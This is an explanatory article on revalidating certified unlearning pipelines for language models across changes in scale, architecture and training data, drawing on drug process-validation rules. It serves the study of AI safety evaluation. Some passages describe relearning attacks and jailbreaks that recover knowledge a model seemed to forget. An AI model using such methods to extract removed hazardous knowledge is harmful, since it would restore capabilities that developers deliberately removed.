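# Revalidating a certified unlearning pipeline after changes in model scale, architecture or training data

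## What is a certified unlearning pipeline, and what does its evidence cover?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a trained model has learned without retraining the model from scratch. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, and some of what they learn is unwelcome, such as a private person's details or the steps of a cyber-attack. Deleting the source documents from storage doesn't change the model, because their effect persists in its billions of weights. Retraining without the documents would solve the problem, but at current model sizes it is too expensive to repeat for every request. According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), earlier shortcuts generally break down at billions of parameters. One of them, SISA, splits the training data into shards so that a deletion requires retraining on only one shard, but this doesn't help a developer who has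 already trained a model the ordinary way.

An unlearning pipeline is the complete, fixed procedure developers use to adjust a finished model, from the data they use to the tests the result must pass. Showing that a pipeline works takes many experiments on particular models. A developer who then wants to run it on models that are larger, built differently or trained on other text has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

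### Forget set, retain set and the usual methods

An unlearning pipeline starts from two collections of text, a forget set that represents the knowledge to remove and a retain set that represents what the model must keep. Classical unlearning research compares the unlearned model with a retrained reference model, the one that the same training would have produced without the forget set. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan et al., 2025) points out that this reference is usually missing for language models, because full retraining is infeasible and outside auditors cannot see proprietary training data. Researchers therefore use a looser goal, that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set but should keep everything else.

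Most methods turn that goal into a single number and adjust the weights to make it small. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the general form:

$$J(\theta)=\lambda_f\,L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda_r\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)+\mu\,\Omega(\theta,\theta_0)$$

Here θ denotes the weights being adjusted and θ₀ the original weights. The forget loss falls as the unwanted knowledge fades. The retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so it rises when the model gets worse at what it should keep. The optional last term penalises moving far from θ₀. The λs and μ set the balance between these terms, which is hard to get right because a heavy retain weight leaves the target knowledge in place and a light one damages the whole model. The forget set only approximates the data behind the target knowledge, since nobody can list every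 document that contributed to a model's knowledge of virology, for example. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed.

Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

**Gradient ascent** trains a model to increase its loss, meaning its error in predicting the next word, on the forget set, whereas ordinary training reduces it. Because the loss has no upper limit, this can wreck the model, so developers commonly combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, a method called gradient difference.

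**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** treats each answer in the forget set as a dispreferred response and lowers its probability relative to a frozen reference model. The objective is bounded, which avoids the runaway behaviour of plain gradient ascent. A later variant, SimNPO, drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** acts on a network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes, rather than on its answers. In a few chosen layers, it disturbs the activations when the input concerns the target topic and keeps them steady for other input.

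In **pretraining data filtering**, the developer screens the training corpus and removes unwanted documents before the model learns from them. Applying this to an existing model would mean repeating pretraining, so filtering suits future models.

### Suppression and removal

A model that no longer answers a question may have lost the answer (removal), or may still hold it in its weights but fail to produce it (suppression). Ordinary questioning cannot distinguish the two, but a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's restraints) or a little further training sometimes can.

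Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave removal an exact meaning. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights afterwards should not differ predictably according to which year is correct. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

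$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

They then estimated how far real methods fall short of that. They divided a set of independent facts into five parts of 157 questions each and applied unlearning to all five. Playing the attacker, they retrained the unlearned model on four parts and measured its accuracy on the fifth. Because the facts are independent, studying four parts cannot teach the fifth, so whatever the model regains on the fifth part was in the weights all along. Their summary measure is

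$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on random wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Even when Deeb and Roger raised RMU's strength until retain accuracy had dropped to 25%, retraining brought back most of what the model had seemed to forget about the dates of historical events.

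The results differed on one dataset of invented people with random birthdays, which the model had learned in a short extra round of training. There, gradient difference and training on wrong answers left recovery rates under 35%, not far above the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. Some benchmarks also plant artificial facts by fine-tuning and then test whether a method removes them. Such a benchmark can overstate how well a pipeline removes knowledge learned in pretraining.

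The 88% figure is for 2024 methods. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) repeated the test with the same split ratios and found that most methods still regained a good deal of forget-set accuracy, while its own method regained less. A weakness of such comparisons is that methods start the attack from different accuracies. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compared versions with nearly equal accuracy before retraining, and the version with its added component still had lower accuracy afterwards. Recovery has thus fallen for some recent methods, though the evidence comes from the people who designed them.

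A low recovery figure can also mislead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Zephyr-7B-β, the methods that looked best before the relearning attack showed the most recovery after it. Three badly damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B recovered at most about one percentage point, but a broken model would be expected to recover little, so this is not evidence that the unlearning worked. On Zephyr, gradient ascent had ruined the model, and retraining raised its *general* accuracy from 26% to 55%, so part of the apparent recovery was repair. Relearning tests therefore need to measure general ability as well. Even then, Deeb and Roger concede that a method hiding each fact in a different part of the network might pass their test without removing any of them. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that even benign fine-tuning brought target knowledge back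 in most of the unlearned models it tested.

### What the pipeline fixes and what it takes as given

The pipeline fixes the method, the learning rate, the layers to edit, the weights in the objective, the forget and retain data, the stopping rule, and the acceptance tests with their thresholds. It takes the model and its training data as given.

The format of the data is a fixed part of the pipeline, though a developer might easily overlook it. Rewriting the forget set in another style changes the pipeline. Deeb and Roger tried the same unlearning task with the facts written as plain text and as multiple-choice questions, and got different results. RMU did better when the forget text was merely related to the test questions, and gradient difference did best when unlearning, attack and test all used the same format.

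The word "fixed" is also ambiguous. Deeb and Roger tuned the unlearning strength for each method to keep the loss of retain accuracy within 5%. A pipeline could fix the resulting strength, or it could fix the tuning rule and use it to set the strength for each new model. Fixing the rule is more likely to work on a new model because the strength is adjusted to that model. But the pipeline then runs slightly differently each time, so the evidence has to show that the rule finds good settings, not just that one setting was good. A certificate should state whether it covers a fixed strength or a fixed tuning rule.

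### Two meanings of "certified"

In the research literature, "certified" unlearning means a mathematical guarantee. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined it by borrowing from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one record can affect a published result. Training involves chance, so a training procedure produces a probability distribution over possible models. The guarantee compares the distribution after unlearning with the distribution that would arise without the deleted data. For every dataset D, every forget set F within it and every set S of possible models:

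$$\Pr[U(\text{Train}(D),D,F)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{Train}(D\setminus F)\in S]+\delta$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. A small ε means that the distributions nearly coincide, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from δ. At ε = 0 and δ = 0 the unlearning is exact.

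Guo and colleagues proved such a guarantee for linear classifiers, a simple kind of model. Their procedure takes one corrective step (a Newton step) that cancels most of a record's influence, computes an upper limit on the remaining error, and masks that error with random noise that the developer must have added during the original training. The proof needs a convex loss with a single lowest point, so that training without the record has only one correct result. The loss of a large neural network has no such single point. The corrective step also requires the Hessian, a table with one entry for every pair of parameters, which would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters.

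Later work relaxed the convexity assumption but added others. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) lists a smooth loss, often with a known smoothness constant, and, in some proofs, a unique minimum or a known smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The survey *SoK* (2026) notes that modern activation functions and losses may violate such assumptions.

Koloskova and colleagues got rid of the conditions on the loss altogether. Their procedure shrinks the weights to a maximum length C₀, then fine-tunes on the retain set for N steps with learning rate η, limiting each gradient to length C₁ and adding random noise to every parameter at each step. In the simplest version the noise variance

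$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 N}\,(C_0+C_1\eta N)^2$$

suffices for the guarantee. Nothing in the formula refers to the architecture or the training data, so on paper this certificate travels to any model. What does not travel is the usefulness of the result. Since every parameter receives noise, the total disturbance grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The experiments used networks of about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, plus a small trainable head on a frozen image model. Going from 20,000 parameters to 8 billion at the same σ would multiply the length of the noise by roughly 630 while the permitted length of the weights stayed where it was. Koloskova and colleagues themselves name very large models as a difficulty.

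The guarantee also applies to particular training records, so a developer who wants to remove everything a model has learned about a class of pathogens would first have to find every record that bears on them. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose reserving the word "unlearning" for the deletion of a specified dataset, judged by comparison with a model retrained without it, and using other names for refusal, suppression and the removal of a topic. By that definition, much of what the methods above do is not unlearning. The wider usage is now too common to avoid, but they are right that a certificate for deleting records does not cover the loss of a capability.

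"Certified" also has an everyday meaning: an auditor examines a procedure and its test results, and attests that the procedure met a stated standard. No regulator appears to issue such attestations for unlearning pipelines, so this kind of certificate remains a proposal, and the groundwork for it is thin. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found no standard framework for verifying unlearning. It cites work in which the same model passed under one criterion and failed under another, and warns that a provider could show only the flattering results. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) scored eleven methods on forgetting, retained ability, resistance to an outsider working out what the provider had deleted, and whether the provider can produce evidence of the deletion. On TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, no method satisfied all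 four criteria. NPO failed only on retained ability, so an auditor who left out that criterion would have passed it.

An attestation is the only kind of certificate available for the models considered here. It covers only what somebody tested, so it lacks the main strength of a proof, which covers every dataset and model that satisfies its assumptions.

### Exact procedures have conditions too

One way to try to avoid this problem is to make the procedure exact, and *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) came close. Its method records enough detail to repeat a training run: which examples went into each small batch and in what order, the random seeds, the learning rate at each step, and periodic checkpoints of the model. To delete some examples, the developer returns to a checkpoint from before the first of them was used and replays the run, replacing them with blank text of zero weight.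 On models of 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, the result matched a separate reference run bit for bit, including the optimizer's internal state.

The match holds only on a single GPU with a pinned software version, numerical format and hardware type. PyTorch, the software library used, does not guarantee identical results across releases or devices. The method also works only if the developer kept the records from the start of training. The definition of "exact" must also specify how the retained examples are batched. When Abdullah X removed the same examples from the smallest model but packed the remaining ones into new batches, the weights came out different, although both runs used the same retained data. Both results are valid because "training without these examples" can describe either procedure.

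Replay time also limits the method. If a request affects m positions scattered at random through the run, the developer must replay about m/(m+1) of it on average, or 95% for twenty examples. When a random 5% of the examples were removed for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Abdullah X also cautions that the reference run and the replay share most of their code, so a bug common to both would go undetected, and that matching weights do not show that the model's behaviour has changed in the way the requester wanted.

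### The evidence as a conditional claim

If bit-exact deletion depends on the make of the GPU, a pipeline that rests on experiments depends on a good deal more, and its certificate should spell the conditions out. A serviceable form is: *the pipeline met acceptance criterion A on models in range R under tests T.*

Xu and colleagues give a strict version of A and T. The evaluator lists the routes by which the target knowledge could be extracted, the kinds of access an attacker might have, and the times after unlearning when the model will be retested. For every combination, residual knowledge must stay below a threshold. Retained ability must stay above a second threshold, and unrelated changes in behaviour must stay below a third. The evaluator declares all the thresholds before judging the results. If a test is not run, the claim is unsupported, which is different from failing the test but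 gives no better grounds for relying on the pipeline.

R, the validated range, is the set of model sizes, architectures and training data that the tests covered. It is easy to leave out because an experimenter who works with one model hardly notices that the choice of model is a test condition.

Suppose, then, that a developer has validated a pipeline for removing dangerous biological knowledge on a dense model with 8 billion parameters. "Dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every word. The pipeline edits certain layers, uses a forget set of biology papers, and has passed its tests, a relearning test among them. The developer now has three more models to treat:

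- **A dense model with 70 billion parameters.** The design is the same but the network is deeper and wider, so a setting that names layers by number points to a different place in it. A larger model may also have stored the same facts more redundantly, in which case the old unlearning strength could be too weak.
- **A mixture-of-experts model.** Here a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. An edit might change the experts, or it might only change the routing and leave the knowledge sitting in experts that the router no longer picks.
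- **A model with a new corpus.** Size and design match the validated model, and every setting can stay as it is. But the new text may teach the target knowledge through documents that the forget set does not represent.

Each of the three lies outside R, so the certificate doesn't directly support success on any of them, though it doesn't predict failure either. The developer could repeat the whole validation each time, which is safe but expensive, or argue that some of the old evidence still applies and test only the rest. Drug manufacturers routinely make the same choice, as part of what they call process validation, when they change equipment or batch size.

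## How do drug manufacturers decide when a changed process must be validated again?

A drug manufacturer can't test every tablet it sells, because many of the tests destroy the tablet. It tests samples, and for the rest it relies on evidence that the process makes the same product every time. Gathering that evidence is called process validation. The main American text on it is the Food and Drug Administration's *Process Validation* (2011), which replaced the agency's 1987 guidance. It starts from the principle that testing the finished product cannot by itself assure quality, so the manufacturer has to design quality into the process and control each step.

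US law requires manufacturers to validate their processes, although the guidance is not binding. Under the statute, a drug counts as "adulterated" if the manufacturer's methods do not conform to good manufacturing practice, even if nobody has found a fault in the drug.

### From design to routine production

FDA divides validation into three stages. In the first, process design, the manufacturer works out what affects the product. Engineers vary several inputs together, such as temperature, mixing time and the properties of an ingredient, because one input may matter only in combination with another. This stage produces a defined process, a range for each important setting, and a strategy for controlling variation. *Process Validation*, a set of FDA training slides (Hamandi, 2023), distinguishes critical quality attributes, which are the properties of the product that must stay within limits,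 from critical process parameters, which are the settings that affect them. For an unlearning pipeline, residual knowledge would be a quality attribute and the learning rate a process parameter.

Manufacturers do much of the design work in laboratory-sized equipment. FDA accepts this but wants them to understand how closely the small process represents the commercial one, since any difference limits what the small experiments can show. It also recommends keeping a flow diagram of the process at each scale for later comparison.

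The next stage, process qualification, tests the design in real conditions. The manufacturer first shows that its building, utilities and equipment work as specified, including under loads similar to those of routine production. It then carries out a process performance qualification (PPQ), in which the usual staff make commercial batches with the actual equipment and ingredients, and the firm samples and tests them more heavily than normal. A written protocol sets the operating conditions, tests, sampling plan, statistical methods and acceptance criteria before the work begins. The manufacturer should not exclude data without a documented scientific reason, and its final report must state clearly whether the process met the protocol's conditions.

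A validation study is of little use without acceptance criteria. In its warning letter *Sombra Cosmetics, Inc* (2024), the FDA rejected a sample validation from a maker of pain-relief creams and hand sanitisers, partly because it included neither acceptance criteria nor the relevant product specifications.

A manufacturer must complete PPQ successfully before it starts selling the drug. FDA allows rare exceptions, such as for radioactive drugs that decay too quickly to wait for the whole study, but each batch must still meet its own release criteria. The manufacturer should base the decision to start selling on data from commercial-scale batches, but it usually doesn't have to explore the whole operating range at that scale if its design data already cover it. An unlearning developer could similarly explore many settings on a small model and confirm the chosen ones on the large model, but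 this is sound only if results on the small model are a good predictor of results on the large one.

The last stage, continued process verification, lasts as long as the manufacturer makes the product. Staff collect data on incoming materials, the product at intermediate steps, the finished drug, complaints and deviations from procedure, and look for trends. The manufacturer continues the heavier sampling from the qualification stage until it can estimate the process's normal variation, after which it can usually sample less. Hamandi describes a short-term phase that produces control limits and a long-term phase in which the firm monitors the process and responds to trends according to the risk.

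This continuous record has largely replaced revalidation at fixed intervals, according to *Change Control and (Re)Validation*, a trade-news item on manufacturing practice. A study repeated every few years shows that the process worked on the days of the study, but it can miss a slow drift between studies. If the routine data already show a stable process, the study adds little. Sterile products are an exception, and manufacturers still requalify equipment periodically, at intervals that depend on how critical it is. Otherwise, a new validation usually follows an event, most often a change. Under FDA's approach, a change that might affect quality sends the process back to the design or qualification stage, rather than into a separate activity called revalidation.

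### One change, from proposal to follow-up

The same trade-news item describes an FDA warning letter to a manufacturer whose customers had complained about a product's viscosity. The firm responded by changing two ingredients without using change control or validating the new process. The complaints were a good reason to make a change, and the new recipe may have been better, but the firm had no adequate evidence of whether it was.

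Under change control, FDA requires a description of the planned change, a justified rationale, an implementation plan, and approval by the quality unit before the change takes effect. The quality unit is the department that accepts or rejects materials, procedures and batches. In this case, the description would have named both ingredients and their replacements and explained why the new ones should correct the viscosity.

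The next step is a risk assessment. Hamandi recommends assigning it to a team with varied backgrounds, including people who know the relevant part of the process, and using criteria the firm has set beforehand. If the firm replaced a thickener, for example, the team might ask whether the new ingredient could react with the active ingredient, slow its release or shorten the product's shelf life.

The team then classifies the change. For drugs with an approved application, US regulations distinguish three classes by the potential effect on quality. The manufacturer needs FDA approval for a major change before it sells the changed product. For a moderate change, it files a supplement but doesn't have to wait for full approval. It lists minor changes in an annual report.

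The amount of testing depends on the risk. A new supplier of the same thickener might require only extra tests on the incoming material. For a chemically different thickener, the firm would probably have to return to small-scale experiments and then make full-size qualification batches. If the results meet the criteria and the quality unit agrees, the new recipe goes into production. The firm then checks whether the change worked. Hamandi suggests using a run chart, a plot of measurements over time, to compare viscosity before and after the change.

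The firm in the warning letter told FDA that it had begun a structured approach to process validation. FDA found this insufficient and wanted a timeline for corrective measures or risk assessments covering products already released without proper validation or testing, as well as a process performance qualification (PPQ) schedule for each marketed product. FDA also criticised the firm's validation in general, which helps explain why its demands went so far beyond one recipe.

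Other uncontrolled changes begin as quick repairs. FDA's *Cosmetic Solutions, LLC* (2024) is a warning letter to a Florida manufacturer whose batch crystallised as it cooled. Staff widened the target temperature range beyond the firm's own process limits for that batch and the following ones, and later added a heating step. The firm had a written change control procedure but did not follow it. When FDA objected, the firm revised the procedure and considered the matter closed. FDA disagreed because the firm had not evaluated how the changes affected the product or checked whether staff had made similar changes to other drugs.

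An engineer might do much the same with an unlearning pipeline. If the first run on a new model badly damages its general ability, the engineer might lower the unlearning strength until the damage looks acceptable. This follows the pipeline if its own tuning rule led to the lower strength. But if the engineer chose the value by judgment, the pipeline has changed, and the old evidence doesn't cover the new version.

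Suppliers sometimes make changes that the manufacturer doesn't see. The maker of pain-relief creams had relied on its suppliers' certificates for the composition of ingredients. FDA lets a firm rely on a supplier's results for strength, quality and purity only if the firm validates those results at the start, revalidates them periodically, and still performs at least one identity test on every incoming lot. A developer who applies unlearning to another company's model, or trains on a purchased corpus, has a similar reason to check the model or data received.

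### How much testing a change needs

Risk assessment leaves a lot to judgement, so regulators have also written rules for common cases. SUPAC-IR, FDA's 1995 guidance on scale-up and other post-approval changes, covers tablets and capsules that release their drug promptly. It sorts changes into levels by their likely effect on the product.

Changes in batch size fall into two levels, measured against the pilot batch or biobatch, which is typically the batch the manufacturer used in its study in people. For batches up to ten times that size, the manufacturer performs its normal release tests, places one batch on long-term stability testing and notifies FDA in the annual report. For larger batches, it also measures how much of the drug has dissolved at several times, collects three months of stability data under accelerated conditions and files a supplement. Neither level requires a new study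 in people. Both apply only if the formulation, procedures and controls stay the same and the equipment has the same design and operating principles.

The rules are much stricter when the type of process changes. For example, a manufacturer that switches from wet granulation, in which a liquid binds the powder into grains, to pressing the dry powder directly into tablets normally needs a new bioequivalence study, even if the batch size stays the same. This study compares how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream and how fast.

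The tenfold limit should not be applied to language models, because it was written for tablets and there is no reason to expect it to hold for unlearning. Under SUPAC-IR, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters would count as the lesser change, since it is an increase by a factor of 8.75. Two other features of the scheme are more useful. The manufacturer measures each increase from the batch it originally tested, so it can't treat a hundredfold increase as two minor tenfold steps. It also has to check whether the process is still of the same type before considering how much larger the batch is. By that reasoning, moving from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model resembles the switch in granulation method more than an increase in batch size.

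ICH Q5E (2004) is a guideline for biological drugs, such as antibodies, that manufacturers produce in living cells. It comes from ICH, the international council through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common guidelines. A small change in the process can alter a biological molecule, but repeating the clinical trials after every change would be impractical. Under Q5E, the manufacturer instead compares the product from before the change with the product from after it. The two need not be identical but must be highly similar, and existing knowledge must be good enough to predict that any remaining differences will not harm safety or efficacy. If both conditions are met, the earlier clinical evidence still applies. If laboratory comparison leaves doubt, the manufacturer may need a bridging study in animals or people.

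This is close to the argument that an unlearning developer would like to make, but there are two difficulties. First, a larger model is supposed to differ from the smaller one, so comparing the two finished models would be uninformative. The developer would have to compare what the pipeline did to each of them, for example through their recovery rates. Second, unlearning has no equivalent of the clinical trials that connect a drug's measured properties to what happens to patients, so nobody can say how much a difference of five percentage points in a relearning test would change the chance that someone extracts a dangerous procedure.

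Under ICH Q12 (2019), the manufacturer and regulator agree on "established conditions", the parts of the process and its controls that are necessary to assure quality. The manufacturer must report changes to these conditions to the regulator, and sometimes needs prior approval. It manages other changes within its own quality system. For an unlearning certificate, the forget set and the acceptance tests would clearly be established conditions. Whether other details count would depend on the method. The make of GPU may matter little to most pipelines, but the exact replay method that Abdullah X tested guarantees a match only on the same type of hardware.

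Q12 also lets a manufacturer agree with the regulator in advance on a protocol that describes a proposed change, its risks, the tests and the acceptance criteria. The manufacturer then performs the tests and, if the results meet the criteria, can usually make the change with less regulatory review. US regulators use a similar arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, for medical devices that contain AI. Such a protocol would suit unlearning well, since developers often know months ahead that a larger model is coming, and it would commit them to a threshold before they had seen any results.

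The European Union's rules overlap heavily with FDA's. Annex 15 (2015), the part of the EU's manufacturing rules on qualification and validation, treats three consecutive batches as a generally acceptable minimum for a conventional validation, whereas FDA's 2011 guidance sets no number. Annex 15 also describes bracketing, in which a manufacturer tests only the extremes of a range, such as the smallest and largest batch sizes, and treats the sizes in between as validated. A developer might similarly test an unlearning pipeline on models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and claim that it works at 30 billion. The developer would have to justify the assumption that nothing unusual happens between the tested sizes. Bracketing doesn't support claims about models larger than the largest one tested.

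### Where the analogy breaks down

These rules draw on things that drug manufacturers know and unlearning developers don't. Take the cooling of a liquid in a tank, the step at which the Florida firm's batch crystallised. If a manufacturer moves to a tank of the same shape with ten times the volume, each side of the tank grows by the cube root of ten, or about 2.15. The surface grows with the square of that number and the volume with its cube, so

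$$\frac{\text{surface per litre, large tank}}{\text{surface per litre, small tank}}=\frac{1}{10^{1/3}}\approx 0.46$$

If heat leaves mainly through the walls, the large tank has less than half as much cooling surface per litre. An engineer can calculate this before making the first batch and plan for slower cooling. Developers have no comparable equation for how much stronger unlearning must be on a model with ten times as many parameters. They can fit a trend to experiments on several models, but it is less reliable outside the range of sizes tested.

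A developer can validate an unlearning pipeline without a theory of how it behaves at different scales. Makers of biological drugs can't calculate everything that living cells will do in a larger vessel either, which is one reason they compare products before and after a change. But without such a theory, a developer has little basis for skipping tests because the change in model size is small. The developer also has a stronger reason to find out where the pipeline fails. FDA does not generally expect drug manufacturers to test a process until it fails, but a developer who has never seen a pipeline fail can't know how close the next model will be to the limit.

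Measurement is the more serious problem. A laboratory can measure how much active ingredient a tablet contains and state the method's error, but no comparable test exists for the knowledge left in a model after unlearning. Testers try to extract that knowledge, and if they fail, they learn only that those attempts did not work, since a better attack may later succeed on the same weights.

Drug makers face a version of this with contamination. If one vial in a thousand contains bacteria, a test of twenty vials chosen at random will miss the problem about 98% of the time, because 0.999²⁰ is about 0.98. The Florida firm had made drugs with water that failed microbial tests, and released the batches after an outside laboratory passed samples of the finished product. FDA answered that contamination is not evenly distributed and that testing batches until the samples pass does not prove the products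 are clean. It called for strict controls earlier in the process. The 2011 guidance likewise recommends that manufacturers pay special attention to operating limits and to monitoring during production when an attribute is hard to sample or detect, as with viruses and microbes.

This is probably the most useful idea unlearning can borrow, because it applies where the final test is weak. A developer can record which documents entered the training corpus, filter them before pretraining where possible, and check that the forget set still represents the target knowledge. During unlearning, they can monitor the changes to the weights and halt the run if those changes leave their usual range. These checks give the developer a reason to suspect a model that passed its final tests after an abnormal run, though they don't prove that the knowledge was removed.

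Manufacturers also test how well a purification step removes viruses by adding a known amount of virus to a small-scale version of the step and measuring how much remains. A developer could similarly teach a model some invented facts and check whether the pipeline removes them. But Deeb and Roger found that facts taught in a short extra round of training can be much easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so this test represents the real task poorly unless the developer plants the facts during pretraining.

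Sampling arguments also depend on chance deciding which vial a patient receives, whereas someone attacking a model chooses prompts deliberately. If one prompt in a million extracts the target knowledge, someone may search for that prompt and publish it for anyone to use. A low average failure rate is therefore much less reassuring for a model than for a drug, and the acceptance tests have to include people who are trying to recover the knowledge.

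Most of change control doesn't require a theory of scale or a good assay. A developer can write down each change before making it, set acceptance criteria before testing, have someone other than the proposer approve the result, and recheck models already released when a test reveals a fault. These practices cost little compared with training a model, but the warning letters show how easily a firm drops them when a product needs a quick repair.

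Continued verification is harder to apply to unlearning. A factory makes the same drug repeatedly, which gives it the long series of comparable results needed to estimate normal variation. A developer may use an unlearning pipeline only a few times a year, each time on a different model, and so may never have such a series. Drug manufacturers can rely on routine monitoring while a process is stable, but this developer would have to decide whether to revalidate for almost every model, because nearly every use of the pipeline would involve a change.

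## Does unlearning after training still work when the model is larger?

Model size is probably what developers will change most often, and a larger model could make unlearning easier or harder. It memorises more of its training text, possibly with more redundancy, but it also has more capacity, so an edit might remove one piece of knowledge without affecting related knowledge. Experimental results so far are mixed. Three groups of researchers report that larger models retain more of what they were meant to unlearn, a fourth found almost no difference over a fourteenfold range of sizes, and a fifth brought a 70-billion-parameter model close to chance on a test of hazardous knowledge.

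### Experiments in which larger models kept more

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) trained four models from scratch, using the GPT-2 design with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. The training text contained biographies of 10,000 invented people, with details such as birthday, university and employer, and questions and answers about half of the people. The models scored around 80% on questions about the other half, so they had learned facts they could use in a new format rather than only sentences to recite.

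The researchers then unlearned one detail at a time, such as the employer, for a sixth of the people, using a forget set of only questions and answers. They tested each model by asking the question directly and by giving it the beginning of a biography to complete. A model that had lost the fact should fail both tests.

The larger models failed the direct questions but completed more of the biographies correctly, so the gap between the two scores grew with model size. This happened with both gradient ascent and SimNPO, in averages over four details and three random seeds. Training the models to answer "I don't know" barely affected how they completed the biographies at any size. A developer who accepted these models based on the direct questions would have been wrong about all of them, and the error would have been greatest for the largest model.

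However, the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the unlearning settings, because both differed between runs. Krishnan and colleagues searched over four learning rates and six retain weights. They chose a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a retain weight of 20 for the two smaller models, and 8 × 10⁻⁵ and 25 for the two larger ones. A lower learning rate and a higher retain weight both make the edit gentler, which could by itself leave more of the biographies intact. The values for the larger models were also the lowest learning rate and the highest retain weight in the search, so better settings may lie outside it.

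Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, held the settings fixed. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. They first taught each version about 20 invented people, using generated portraits and 100 questions per person. This matters because they had found that models trained on earlier benchmarks of this kind learned so little that there was hardly anything to forget. With the new material, the 7B model reproduced 91.5% of the facts and the 13B model 96.4%.

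They then unlearned a fifth of the data with each of five methods, using the same learning rate and five passes at both model sizes. The table gives the percentage of exact answers on "single-hop" questions, which name the person. "Multi-hop" questions show only the picture, so the model must first recognise the person.

| Method | Target answers left, 7B | Target answers left, 13B | Retained answers kept, 7B | Retained answers kept, 13B |
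|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27.14 | 40.00 | 56.70 | 68.30 |
| Gradient difference | 28.57 | 40.71 | 74.55 | 78.12 |
| KL minimisation (stays close to the original model on retained data) | 27.14 | 40.00 | 56.70 | 67.86 |
| DPO (trains the model to prefer a refusal) | 42.14 | 44.64 | 71.43 | 64.73 |
| NPO | 21.79 | 36.07 | 50.45 | 62.95 |

Every method left more target answers in the larger model. NPO, the most effective method at both sizes, left 21.79% at 7B and 36.07% at 13B, and the gap was about as wide on multi-hop questions. The 13B model had learned the facts five points better before unlearning, but that difference is too small to account for the 14-point gap.

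The right-hand columns suggest that the same recipe changed the larger model less in every respect, which is a simpler explanation than the target information being harder to remove. With four of the five methods, the 13B model also kept more of the answers it was supposed to keep. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, NPO lowered the 7B model's score by 2.6 points and the 13B model's by only 0.3. Kwon and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models storing information more redundantly, but they did not test this. A stronger edit at 13B might have reached 21.79% with no more damage than the 7B model suffered. The DPO results don't fit the explanation that the edit was too weak, because the 13B model kept fewer of the answers it was supposed to keep and still gave slightly more target answers.

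Another of their measures shows almost no effect of size. It ranks the true answer among all the candidate answers by the probability the model assigns to each. A score of 100 means the true answer always comes first, and a random ordering would average 50. On single-hop questions after NPO, the score was 52.15 at 7B and 50.02 at 13B. Both scores are close to chance, yet the 13B model still answered more than a third of direct questions correctly. The ranking test uses a different prompt, which may explain the discrepancy.

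Both of these experiments used invented facts. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) tests a reinforcement learning method, PURGE, for removing knowledge of real famous people that models learned in ordinary pretraining. The model writes several answers to a question about, say, Stephen King. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains none of about fifty terms associated with him, and 0 otherwise. Training makes answers that score above the group average more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

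Most of the PURGE tests used Phi-3-Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The effect was modest, with the score on direct questions about the targets falling from 0.523 to 0.422. Further tests applied PURGE to Qwen2.5, an open family of models from Alibaba, at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The larger models retained more of the targeted knowledge on all three types of test, which were fill-in-the-blank items, direct questions and adversarial prompts. General ability stayed stable at every size.

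Zaradoukas and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to unlearn, but the trend they report is in the scores after unlearning, and a larger model usually knows more about famous people to begin with. Suppose a small model answers 20% of the questions correctly and loses a quarter of that knowledge, while a large one answers 40% and loses half. The small model ends at 15% and the large one at 20%, so the large model looks harder to unlearn even though it lost twice the share of its knowledge. To show that unlearning gets harder with size, researchers would have to compare each model's scores before and after unlearning.

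### Experiments in which size made little difference

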